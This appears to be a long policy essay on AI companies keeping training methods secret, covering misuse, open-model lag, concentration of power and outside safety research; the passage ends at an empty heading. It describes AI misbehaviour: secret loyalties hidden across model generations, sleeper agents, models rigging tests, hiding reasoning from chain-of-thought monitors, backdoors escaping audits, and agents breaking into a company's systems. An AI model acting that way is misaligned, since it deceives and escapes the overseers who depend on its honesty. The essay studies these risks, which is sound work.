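These figures are easy to misread because the lag in months can be short while the gap in capability is wide. A typical calculation, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), counts the time from when a closed model first scored at least as well as an open model to the open model's release. This measures the age of the capability that open models have just matched. It does not show when they will match today's best closed model. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK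 AISI and CAISI, 2026) reached a similar verdict on Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model.

The lag between closed and open models also doesn't measure how long a secret lasts. An open developer can match a closed model through distillation, more computing power or a different method, while the original method stays secret. Conversely, a rival may have stolen the method long ago and used it only in closed models. The lag is also measured from one release to another, and a developer may have found its method well before the first release. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, for example, counts four months between the releases of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1.

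Keeping a method secret does little to prevent misuse, though, once criminals can download a model with the same dangerous capability. Open models take roughly four months on average to catch up, and that is with frontier developers already keeping most of their methods secret. Open models would presumably catch up sooner if companies published everything, but nobody knows how much sooner. Stricter secrecy might lengthen the delay.

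### A capability that keeps getting cheaper

A policy can target the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that controls on the frontier are much more practical, because frontier training needs ever more chips, which governments can hope to track. But the worst kinds of misuse depend on fixed capabilities, which may be extremely expensive when they first appear but quickly become cheaper to reproduce.

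Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She says a high-end gaming chip can often do what needed a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

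Toner writes about access to models, but the argument also applies to methods. Better methods are a large part of why a given capability gets cheaper, so withholding them should slow the fall in cost, but it can't stop it, because outside researchers find methods too. A plan to permanently deny a capability to terrorists would therefore need increasingly intrusive controls and would still become less effective.

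Toner accepts that AI may soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks. She wants society to prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Governments could, for instance, help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop antivirals that work against many viruses. She stresses that she isn't an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity and offers these ideas as sketches.

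She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of the capability. She favours limited measures to do this, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that work on defences can start before it exists.

### What extra months buy

Defenders can prepare both during the warning period before a capability appears and during the delay before it spreads to attackers. Suppose they need 9 months to prepare, get warning 3 months before the capability appears at the frontier, and it spreads to attackers 4 months after it appears. If they start preparing as soon as they are warned, they have 3 + 4 = 7 months, which is 2 months too few.

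If secrecy delays the spread by a month, attackers have one month less in which the defences aren't ready. A second month closes the gap. A third is useful mainly in case the defensive work takes longer than planned. Warning defenders a month earlier would help exactly as much as a month's delay, so a company that conceals the capability along with the method may cancel the benefit of the delay, because defenders start preparing later.

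All of this assumes that defenders start work when the warning comes. The table shows how many months attackers have the capability before the defences are finished.

| When defenders start | No extra delay | 2 months' extra delay | 6 months' extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the warning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| When the capability appears | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| When it spreads to attackers | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In the bottom row, nobody uses the buffer to build defences. Secrecy still postpones the attacks, which is worth something, but the dangerous period is just as long when it comes. In practice, defences become useful gradually, and nobody knows beforehand whether they will take 9 months or 19, so months of delay beyond the second can be worth more than the example suggests. But the value of a delay still depends heavily on whether somebody is using it to build defences.

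### Resilience as the alternative

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, prioritise work on defences in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the core techniques for building AI are well known and that rival states can match frontier capabilities within months, so nonproliferation can delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most. They also think nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on one barrier. A breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could remove that barrier, and the damage would be worse if nobody had prepared.

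They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever its source. Their main example is software security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. The two accept that such transitions can be painful, as when teenagers in the early years of the internet knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline. They also point out that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well, and that governments can make these harder to get without controlling AI at all.

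Much of their essay argues against government restrictions on what companies may release, which they see as a threat to liberty. That objection is weaker against a company that chooses not to publish a method. But their doubt about how much delay nonproliferation can achieve applies to both government restrictions and voluntary secrecy.

They also explain why governments might waste the time. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the American federal government isn't good at this. The executive can restrict a few AI companies on its own, and putting the burden on the firms that create the risk is morally satisfying. If they are right, the bottom row of the table is a realistic possibility, and secrecy could make it more likely by letting politicians think they had dealt with the problem.

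Defenders may adapt too slowly for resilience to work. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Even quick defenders can be too slow. In October 2026, Aiden Ament, Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so it has to reach users very quickly. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web reports that the model-hosting company Hugging Face used the older GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

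Toner concedes that adaptation may fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Faster progress would shorten both the warning and the time before a capability spreads. Hospitals and power companies would still need just as long to replace their systems, or longer if they faced several threats at once.

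One danger she mentions is a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer would then last only as long as the technique stayed secret and nobody else discovered it.

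## How secrecy concentrates capability and power

While a method stays secret, only its owner can use it. Secrecy is meant to keep the method from terrorists, but it also keeps it from competitors, universities, courts and parliaments.

"Concentration" can refer to markets, technical capability or political power. In a concentrated market, a few companies make most of the sales. Concentration of technical capability means that only a few organisations can build or run the best systems, whether or not they sell them. Concentration of political power means that a few people can decide or act without effective checks by others. Each can exist without the others. A laboratory might have the best model in the world and no customers, and many dictators have held power without AI. So anyone who thinks secret training methods threaten democracy has to show how a lead in methods becomes a lead in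 capability, and how that becomes power over other people.

### How a lead could grow

One way secrecy concentrates capability is through sales. A better method makes a better product, and the revenue buys chips for the next model. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar compare frontier AI to a natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to develop and very little to supply to one more customer. They expect rising costs to reduce the number of frontier developers. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.)

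Secrecy can also concentrate capability without bringing a company any customers. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so a company can use its best model to look for methods to build the next one. A secret method that improves the company's model therefore also speeds up the search for further methods, which the company can keep secret too.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on models that companies use only internally, suggests that a company has a reason not to release its best system, since competitors could use it to speed up their own research. At the time, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. Google's engineers had a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that outsiders could not use. Companies also hold models back to test their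 safety, which the commentary supports.

The same delay gives a company a larger lead when research speeds up. Suppose a company keeps each new method secret for six months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods bring a threefold gain each year, so six months of secret progress is equivalent to having about 1.7 times the computing power (the square root of three). If AI made the research ten times faster, the company would make five years of ordinary progress in those six months, and its lead would be equivalent to having 3^5, or 243, times the computing power. Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much, because experiments need chips as well as ideas.

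Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best released models, which suggests that the best released models have not built up this kind of lead so far. But that comparison leaves out unreleased models, so an internal lead could grow for some time before outsiders noticed.

### What publication changes when chips are scarce

Publishing a secret pretraining recipe might not remove the lead it creates, because only developers who can afford to follow the recipe can use it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any university, open-source group or start-up could raise. Belfield, who models his proposed institutions on nuclear governance, also points out that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear materials. Many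 steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear exporters' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Publishing a leading developer's secret methods reduces its advantage over others but doesn't remove the part that comes from computing power. Suppose, as a simplification, that a developer's strength is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and that the leader's secret methods are three times as efficient as the public ones. Using the public methods, a rival with the same number of chips is behind by a factor of 3, and a university with a thousandth of the chips is behind by a factor of 3,000. If the leader publishes its methods, the rival catches up, but the university is still behind by a factor of 1,000.

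Publication would therefore spread frontier capability mainly among organisations that already have the chips. This would still help limit concentration of power, since one developer would find it harder to dominate four equally capable rivals than four that lag behind it. Post-training and inference methods that need little compute are an exception because organisations with few chips could use them too, but the misuse argument for secrecy is also strongest for these methods.

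Better methods could eventually make chips matter less. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. But the leader can use efficient methods too, and run them on more chips, so a general gain in efficiency lowers the cost of entry without necessarily reducing the leader's advantage.

Some advocates of openness accept most of this. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues for a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, access to state-of-the-art models, and public and philanthropic funding. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest private laboratories, but hopes that having fewer resources would push its researchers towards designs and safety techniques that those laboratories overlook. His proposal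 depends on funding at least as much as on publication.

### From a technical lead to political power

A technical lead already gives a company some power over other people's work. Konwinski recounts that in 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems with it. Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski was troubled less by the policy itself than by the company's assumption that it was entitled to set it.

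Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme outcome, in which the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as people) could become a de facto world government. This would require a very large "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The note also acknowledges that progress may hit bottlenecks, competitors may soon catch up, and governments may cope with the changes without much trouble.

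*AI-Enabled Coups* is about how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. The AI it considers would be far more capable than any that existed in 2025, surpassing top human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways such systems could make a coup easier.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes a risk it calls singular loyalty, in which AI systems obey only a leader. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems loyal only to the leader replaced them, that check would disappear. According to the paper, AI is unlikely to be slavishly obedient by default, since many people will want military systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and could argue that military robots should simply follow orders. In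 a crisis, the government might deploy the robots before anyone had settled how they should respond to an illegal order.

Publishing training methods would do almost nothing to prevent a leader from staging a coup with loyal robots, because the leader could demand obedience openly. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson said such a coup could succeed without exclusive access to AI, since the strategy is obvious once the robots are loyal.

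A system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Today an executive would need skilled engineers to build such a system, and one of them would probably reveal the plan. If AI systems did the engineering, the executive could order them to hide the loyalty in the next generation of systems, which would hide it in the one after that, and so on until an army bought a system with the same hidden loyalty. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their true goals until they can act on them, though Forethought considered the deception of 2025 basic and easy to discover.

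Secret methods matter most for this kind of coup. An auditor with weaker AI than the company and no knowledge of its training techniques may well miss what is hidden in the company's systems. The authors want auditors to see the training data, the code and its change history. A published paper would help auditors understand the technique, but wouldn't show what the company had done in a particular training run.

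Exclusive access gives a few people capabilities that nobody else has. An executive or senior official might direct millions of AI workers to find flaws in military computers, or to design drones and build them in automated factories. They could seize power without most of the army. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to. A tenth of the forces may be enough if the rest believe that everyone else has already gone along.

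Publication could help here by letting rivals build comparable systems, but the shortage of chips limits how much it would help. Forethought notes that a few people could keep an exclusive advantage even if others had the same model, because whoever has the most computing power can run the most copies and give each one more computing time on each problem.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He suggested a 40% chance for each of two steps, which gives 16% for both, and then wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or the government might attempt a coup. The estimate is not much use as a forecast. His reasoning depends heavily on AI being able to replace soldiers and researchers almost completely, so anyone who doubts that should put the risk much lower.

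### Strong security and shared capabilities

Forethought asks AI companies to maintain very strong security and also to share their capabilities with others. These requests are compatible. Security should stop people from copying the weights, tampering with training, or using a version without safeguards. Sharing lets several independent parties use the finished system on the company's servers, where others can monitor what they do.

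The security has to work even against the company's own senior executives, who are the most likely to insert a secret loyalty into a model. The proposed safeguards therefore include having several people review all the code and giving different teams control of different stages of development. Another is to take a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and store it in several places, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered the model. Much of this would also hinder foreign spies.

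How widely they would share depends on the capability.

| Capability | Who should have access, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Cyber | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy | The public in most cases; otherwise a broad group that includes all political parties and foreign governments |

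A company could do all this without publishing its training methods, though auditors would see them. Giving more people access would still carry some risk, because a spy could bribe or trick any of them. But the company can close a legislator's account if a spy gets into it, whereas it can't take back a method that a spy has learned.

### When a few dozen people judge safety

Secrecy could be dangerous even if nobody wanted to seize power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, and thinks there is a good chance somebody will train one before 2030.

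Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after they had it. He expects them to hide AGI for longer while they use it to automate their own research, because they will fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in many outside experts, since each of them might leak the secret.

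He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman system that has goals its makers did not intend and that the people in charge wrongly believe is safe. If the system did have the intended goals, the same small group would have unprecedented power, and he worries that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it. For instance, they might ask the AI how to avoid standing trial for risks they had taken earlier.

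Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret American AGI project while the American public does not. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, but they failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. One case doesn't show how often secrecy fails, and a rival that knows about a project may still lack the technical details. But Kokotajlo's argument requires only that the rival know the project exists and roughly how far it has got, which is much easier to discover than a working method.

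Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would cause a race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever companies announce, and that a serious slowdown would need international coordination. He also says he had not taken concentration of power seriously enough and had assumed the solution was for good people to get to AGI first. "I am not confident in the above," he writes, and he is even less confident in any particular set of policies, such as his proposal to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access.

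None of this commits him to publishing training methods. He wants the public to know what the latest systems can do and to be able to criticise the people making decisions about them. He also wants scientists to study the models and challenge the safety case, the company's structured argument that its system is acceptably safe, without terrorists getting access to the weights. He accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this risk. He is probably right about safety cases. Announcing a new capability is riskier, since a rival that knows something is possible may stop wasting effort on other approaches.

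These disclosures could spread some political power even if computing power stayed concentrated, because senators can object to a dangerous project only if they know about it.

### Who sees the whole inside a company

Strict security also concentrates knowledge within a company. The compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe prevent leaks partly by limiting how many people know the whole system. But a researcher who sees one component may not know what the system is for. An engineer could improve a technique for making models follow instructions without knowing that another team was changing whose instructions the models would follow. The executives who set up the compartments could still see the purpose of the combined work.

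Employees currently act as a check on AI companies' secrecy and power. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that staff who move between companies limit how much any one company can hide and how far it can get ahead. Davidson agreed that they keep companies more evenly matched, but thought that some of the protection comes from employing humans at all, because they will talk if their company does something alarming. Restricting information to separate teams weakens this protection, since employees can report only what they know, and replacing researchers with AI would remove most of it.

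Davidson and his co-authors also want companies to divide up the work, but their aim is to divide control over development so that nobody could tamper with a model alone. A company that divides knowledge very strictly can defeat this purpose, because a reviewer who sees only a fragment of the code can't recognise a hidden loyalty spread across several fragments. The company could instead let a few reviewers from different teams see everything, preferably people who don't all answer to the same executive. Any of these reviewers could leak the method, but they could also report any tampering they found.

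Publishing the method would help less, because employees mainly need to know how their company is using it, and that isn't in a technical paper.

### The case against more developers

People who favour keeping methods with a few developers can reply that spreading capability makes other dangers worse. Competing developers have a reason to move fast and neglect safety, because a company that pauses may fall behind. If publishing a method brings more companies to the frontier, more of them set the pace and, as Barnett and Scher warn, it becomes harder to get them all to stop.

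More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that each project to build very advanced AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With five projects, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. To bring that back down to 5%, competition and outside scrutiny would have to reduce the risk from each project to about 1%. Real projects would not be independent, since they could learn from each other's mistakes or share the same flaw, and a project without competitors might be riskier. But cutting each project's risk to a fifth is a demanding standard, and people who want more developers should explain how they would meet it.

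Sharing a dangerous method also raises the risk of misuse, because each new holder may leak it, sell it or protect it badly. Davidson nevertheless ranked AI-enabled coups above AI-assisted bioterrorism in importance, though he said he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He argued that very few people want to kill everyone, while many want more power, and some of them will already control advanced AI. His ranking is more plausible for a general method that speeds up AI research than for one that mainly helps people design pathogens, because a company with a pathogen-design method has good reason to worry more about terrorists than about its own executives.

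Someone worried about concentrated power can still doubt that publication is the remedy, because several rival developers with separate secrets may check one another quite well. Davidson thinks two laboratories could provide many of the benefits. Each could train its models in its own way and examine the other's for secret loyalties. An army could use one company's system to control a robot and let the other company's system shut it down. Separate methods might make this check stronger, because systems built from the same published recipe would be more likely to share a weakness.

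This works only if the two companies are close in capability and let each other inspect their systems. Companies that guard trade secrets will be reluctant to allow such inspections. Rivalry also does little to restrain a head of state who demands obedient AI from every supplier. Davidson thinks a few competing companies might be in quite a weak position to refuse.

### One Western project or several

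Governments could instead merge the West's frontier developers into a single project. Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would begin with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. He argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or individual states.

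In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson are doubtful about merging the Western projects. They accept that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but regulation could also reduce some of it, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. They are unsure how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down later, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects, steal more aggressively or even blockade Taiwan.

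They are also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. It would give attackers fewer security systems to breach and would get more help from the government. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. They suspect merging would do more to protect model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger reason to try.

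They are more confident that power would become more concentrated. No other Western developer would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and no competitor would push the project to sell its best systems widely and cheaply. The project would also be closer to the government than any one of several companies would be. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but a powerful project could change those rules, whereas competition forces a company to behave in certain ways to survive.

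Their best guess is that a single project would be harmful on balance, but they call the question very unclear and say that anyone who is very confident that centralising would be good "shouldn't be". They would reconsider, for example, if the government could secure one project but not several, or if regulation could not restrain the race between companies. They might also be wrong if AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons is a bigger danger than they think. They put the risk of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone with a much higher estimate could accept most of their analysis and still prefer a single project.

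Davidson later added that a carefully designed single project could make a coup less likely than it is today, because so little now constrains AI companies. He still thought several regulated projects would be better. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers the pros and cons of a project run by several countries, which might at least prevent any one government from controlling it.

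Publishing methods would be a weak check on a single Western project, because nobody else in the West would have enough chips to match it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest two more direct measures. A government could require the leading project to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the project sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) used for its best one.

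At the combined fifteenfold annual growth in computing power and methods cited earlier, a factor of ten amounts to about ten months of progress. If AI research sped up, the buyers would be fewer months behind, and the gap would still be no more than a factor of ten. A rule that let the leader keep its models for a fixed number of months would allow the gap to widen as research sped up. Selling weights would give other developers a strong model without the cost of training it, and the leader could keep its methods secret. The buyers would still need chips to run the model and enough security to prevent its theft.

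## What outside safety researchers cannot study

If a leading developer sold its weights, as Hadshar and Davidson suggest, the buyers could run and alter the model but would not learn how the company had trained it. Safety researchers outside the company don't know this either. Several of the things they most want to know about a model depend on its training, and only the company can look them up.

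### Questions that depend on training

Researchers monitor a reasoning model partly by reading its chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This works only while the model writes down the reasoning it relies on. If training penalises a model for writing suspicious things, it may learn to leave them out and do them anyway. A company can cause this by accident. In *How useful is the information you get* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, worries about spillover from training only the final answers to look respectable. The same network writes the reasoning, so the habit may carry over. Shlegeris would like to know how strong this effect is in the best models.

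Companies also train models to have a certain character, such as being honest and considerate, and use reinforcement learning to make them better at difficult tasks. These two kinds of training can conflict. A model rewarded whenever its code passes a test may learn to rig the test, even if its character training taught it to be honest. Shlegeris thinks the details of how companies combine the two might matter a good deal for judging the risk of scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

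When a model behaves strangely, researchers also want to know which training data caused the behavior. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions what the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment", the possibility that a model trained on many claims that AIs behave badly becomes more likely to behave badly itself. Finding out whether this happened to a particular model would require searching its training data.

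| Question | What outputs can show | What weights can show | What only the method or data can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did training put pressure on the chain of thought? | Whether the reasoning fits the model's behaviour, if the company displays it | Whether the network's internal activity contains something the text omits | Whether the company rewarded or penalised the reasoning, on purpose or by accident |
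| How did the company mix character and safety training with capability training? | How the model behaves when a task conflicts with its professed values | How easily further training removes the safe behaviour | The order and proportions of the training, and what earned a reward when the aims conflicted |
| Which data produced a behaviour? | When the behaviour appears, and sometimes a memorised passage | Which parts of the network are involved | What the data contained, and whether the behaviour goes away if the company removes some of it and trains again |

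Outsiders can work around some of these gaps by experimenting on other models. They could fine-tune an open-weight model on stories about rogue AIs and see whether it behaves worse. If it did, that would show that such data can have this effect, but not that it did in the company's model. Outsiders also cannot check a company's own explanations, such as when OpenAI's researchers attributed the harder-to-follow reasoning of its recent models partly to their training methods.

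One reader replied to Shlegeris that character training is already fairly open, since OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has written about its models' characters and worked on an open implementation. This helps, but a specification describes the character a company wants, not how the company trained for it or what else it was training for.

### What auditors can do with more access

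Auditors, who assess a system for risks, face similar limits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the system inputs and examine its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the auditor examine the full weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access, a term introduced in the paper, means information about how the company built and uses the system, including its training method, code, data and internal test results.

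At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly worked with black-box access. Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why this was not enough. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they easily miss rare failures and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They can't study a model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the model declined a dangerous request or a filter blocked its answer. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

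White-box access allows much stronger tests. Auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search efficiently for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also fine-tune the model to bring out harmful abilities that it doesn't normally display. But even full white-box access doesn't let auditors evaluate the training method or the data. For that they need outside-the-box access, which also lets them trace problems to the developer's decisions and helps them choose what to test next.

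A company can give auditors most of the benefits of white-box access without giving up control of the weights. Auditors can run whatever analysis they like on the company's computers, while the company prevents them from copying the model. A method is harder to share this way because an auditor who has understood it will remember it.

Knowing the method doesn't replace testing the model, because a company may describe its training accurately and still have a model that behaves badly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. Google took this argument much further in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.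 It may well be true of performance, but auditors also want to know why a system behaves as it does and whether it will continue to do so.

Casper and colleagues also say that most academic work on evaluating AI systems has historically used models whose weights, data and methodology were openly available, though they don't give a count. If they are right, much of what academics know about how training affects safety comes from models other than the ones most people use. The findings probably carry over to the widely used models if companies train them in similar ways, but outsiders can't tell how similar the training is.

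### What companies disclose about training

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public about their main model. The average score was about 41. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and training methods. IBM earned all 34 points, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

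Three of those indicators cover training methods. A company earns points for disclosing the stages of training, the objective at each stage, and code that lets others train and run the model. About half the companies disclosed the stages and objectives, a smaller share than in earlier editions, and only IBM released the code. Anthropic's points all came from explaining how it acquires data, so it earned none for its methods. Even a company that earned the points for stages and objectives could leave every question in the table above unanswered, because neither indicator requires it to disclose how it balanced one kind of training against another.

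The companies disclosed more about what their models can do than about the dangers. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of capabilities, but only four both tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having already seen the questions.

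Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may keep their computing infrastructure secret because they regard it as a competitive advantage. Neither reason concerns keeping dangerous knowledge from terrorists. Wan and colleagues also stress that the scores vary too widely for outside pressures to explain them, and conclude that companies largely choose how open to be. Openness was probably easier for IBM than for OpenAI, because IBM sells to businesses and has less of a technical lead to protect.

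The index is becoming outdated. It covers the flagship models of May 2025, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, though Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described it as the current edition in October 2026. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but part of the fall is due to stricter scoring, because the researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and tightened others. Companies also cooperated less. Of those approached in 2024, 74% submitted reports, compared with 30% in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the project.

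Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing their methods. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 overall, although anyone can download their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. Some other developers disclose more, including a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, but outsiders usually cannot find out what data shaped a leading open-weight model.

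### How far ahead insiders are

Shlegeris has tried to estimate how useful this inside information is. He imagined seeing in advance everything he was going to learn about AI, including rumours. He then asked how far ahead he would have to see for this to help him make AI go well as much as a job at a frontier company with access to its private information would. His median guess was about 2.5 months.

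The estimate comes from his own judgement and conversations. He says it is similar to the median view of the company staff he has asked, and that he would like a proper survey. He talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time and hears a good deal that isn't widely known, so an academic without those contacts would presumably learn much more from the job than he would. The figure measures how valuable the information is to him rather than how long it stays secret, and some details of how companies train their models may never come out.

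He thinks the most important thing insiders know is how companies train their models to be safe and what problems they run into. He ranks early knowledge of new models' capabilities second, and architecture and algorithms last. He names only three architectural or algorithmic secrets that mattered for safety.

AI company staff appear to have known three things before outside researchers did, though all three are now largely public. The first was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best model size and amount of training data for a given amount of computing power. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before DeepMind published them, and the laws would have helped outsiders predict progress. The second was that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not by itself produce massive gains in capability. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff knew this well before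 others did. The third was the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason in a chain of thought, which has mattered a lot for both capability and safety. OpenAI kept its first such model, o1, secret for about ten months.

His wider view is a serious objection to the idea that secret methods leave safety researchers without the knowledge they need. He argues that no publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, matters for understanding whether AI systems will have the goals their makers intend. Most of what researchers know about that risk doesn't depend on the details of training. Outsiders can also use open-weight models to study many of the aspects of training that matter, including reinforcement learning. If he is right, publishing every company's algorithms would help competitors much more than it would help safety researchers.

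He is persuasive about most efficiency tricks, since a safety researcher loses little by not knowing how a company made its training run 20% faster. But his objection applies mainly to architecture and algorithms. Among other things, he says he would like to know how companies combine safety and capability training and how much pressure they put on the chain of thought, and these are also facts about methods. He also limits his claim to models broadly similar to today's transformers. A few months after he wrote, OpenAI released Astra, and its reported use of recurrence looks like an architectural secret that matters for safety. But OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor, so outsiders learned about that consequence without learning the design.

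Other readers questioned the estimate. One had the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets from outside researchers, and found this hard to reconcile with how close open models seemed to be. Perhaps distillation accounted for more of the open models' performance than Shlegeris thought, or perhaps the secrets didn't matter much. Another pointed out that insiders can run their own experiments, which teaches them more than reading about other people's. A third thought insiders might sometimes understand less, because people who believe they have the secret to a capability may ignore outside research on it.

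Shlegeris expects the gap to shrink in the near term, because competition pushes companies to release their models quickly. But he warns it could grow much larger if one company pulls ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up its research. That company would have less reason to release its best models, and its staff might stop gossiping. Companies may also sell more finished applications that reveal less about the model inside.

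If research sped up tenfold, a 2.5-month gap would put insiders ahead by 25 months of progress at today's pace. Outside researchers might spend those months studying systems the company had already replaced, and the public might object to a decision only after it had become irreversible. His small estimate for 2026 is therefore only somewhat reassuring. He thinks that he knows enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions now, but that companies may be most secretive when outsiders most need the information.

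### Safety research that stays inside

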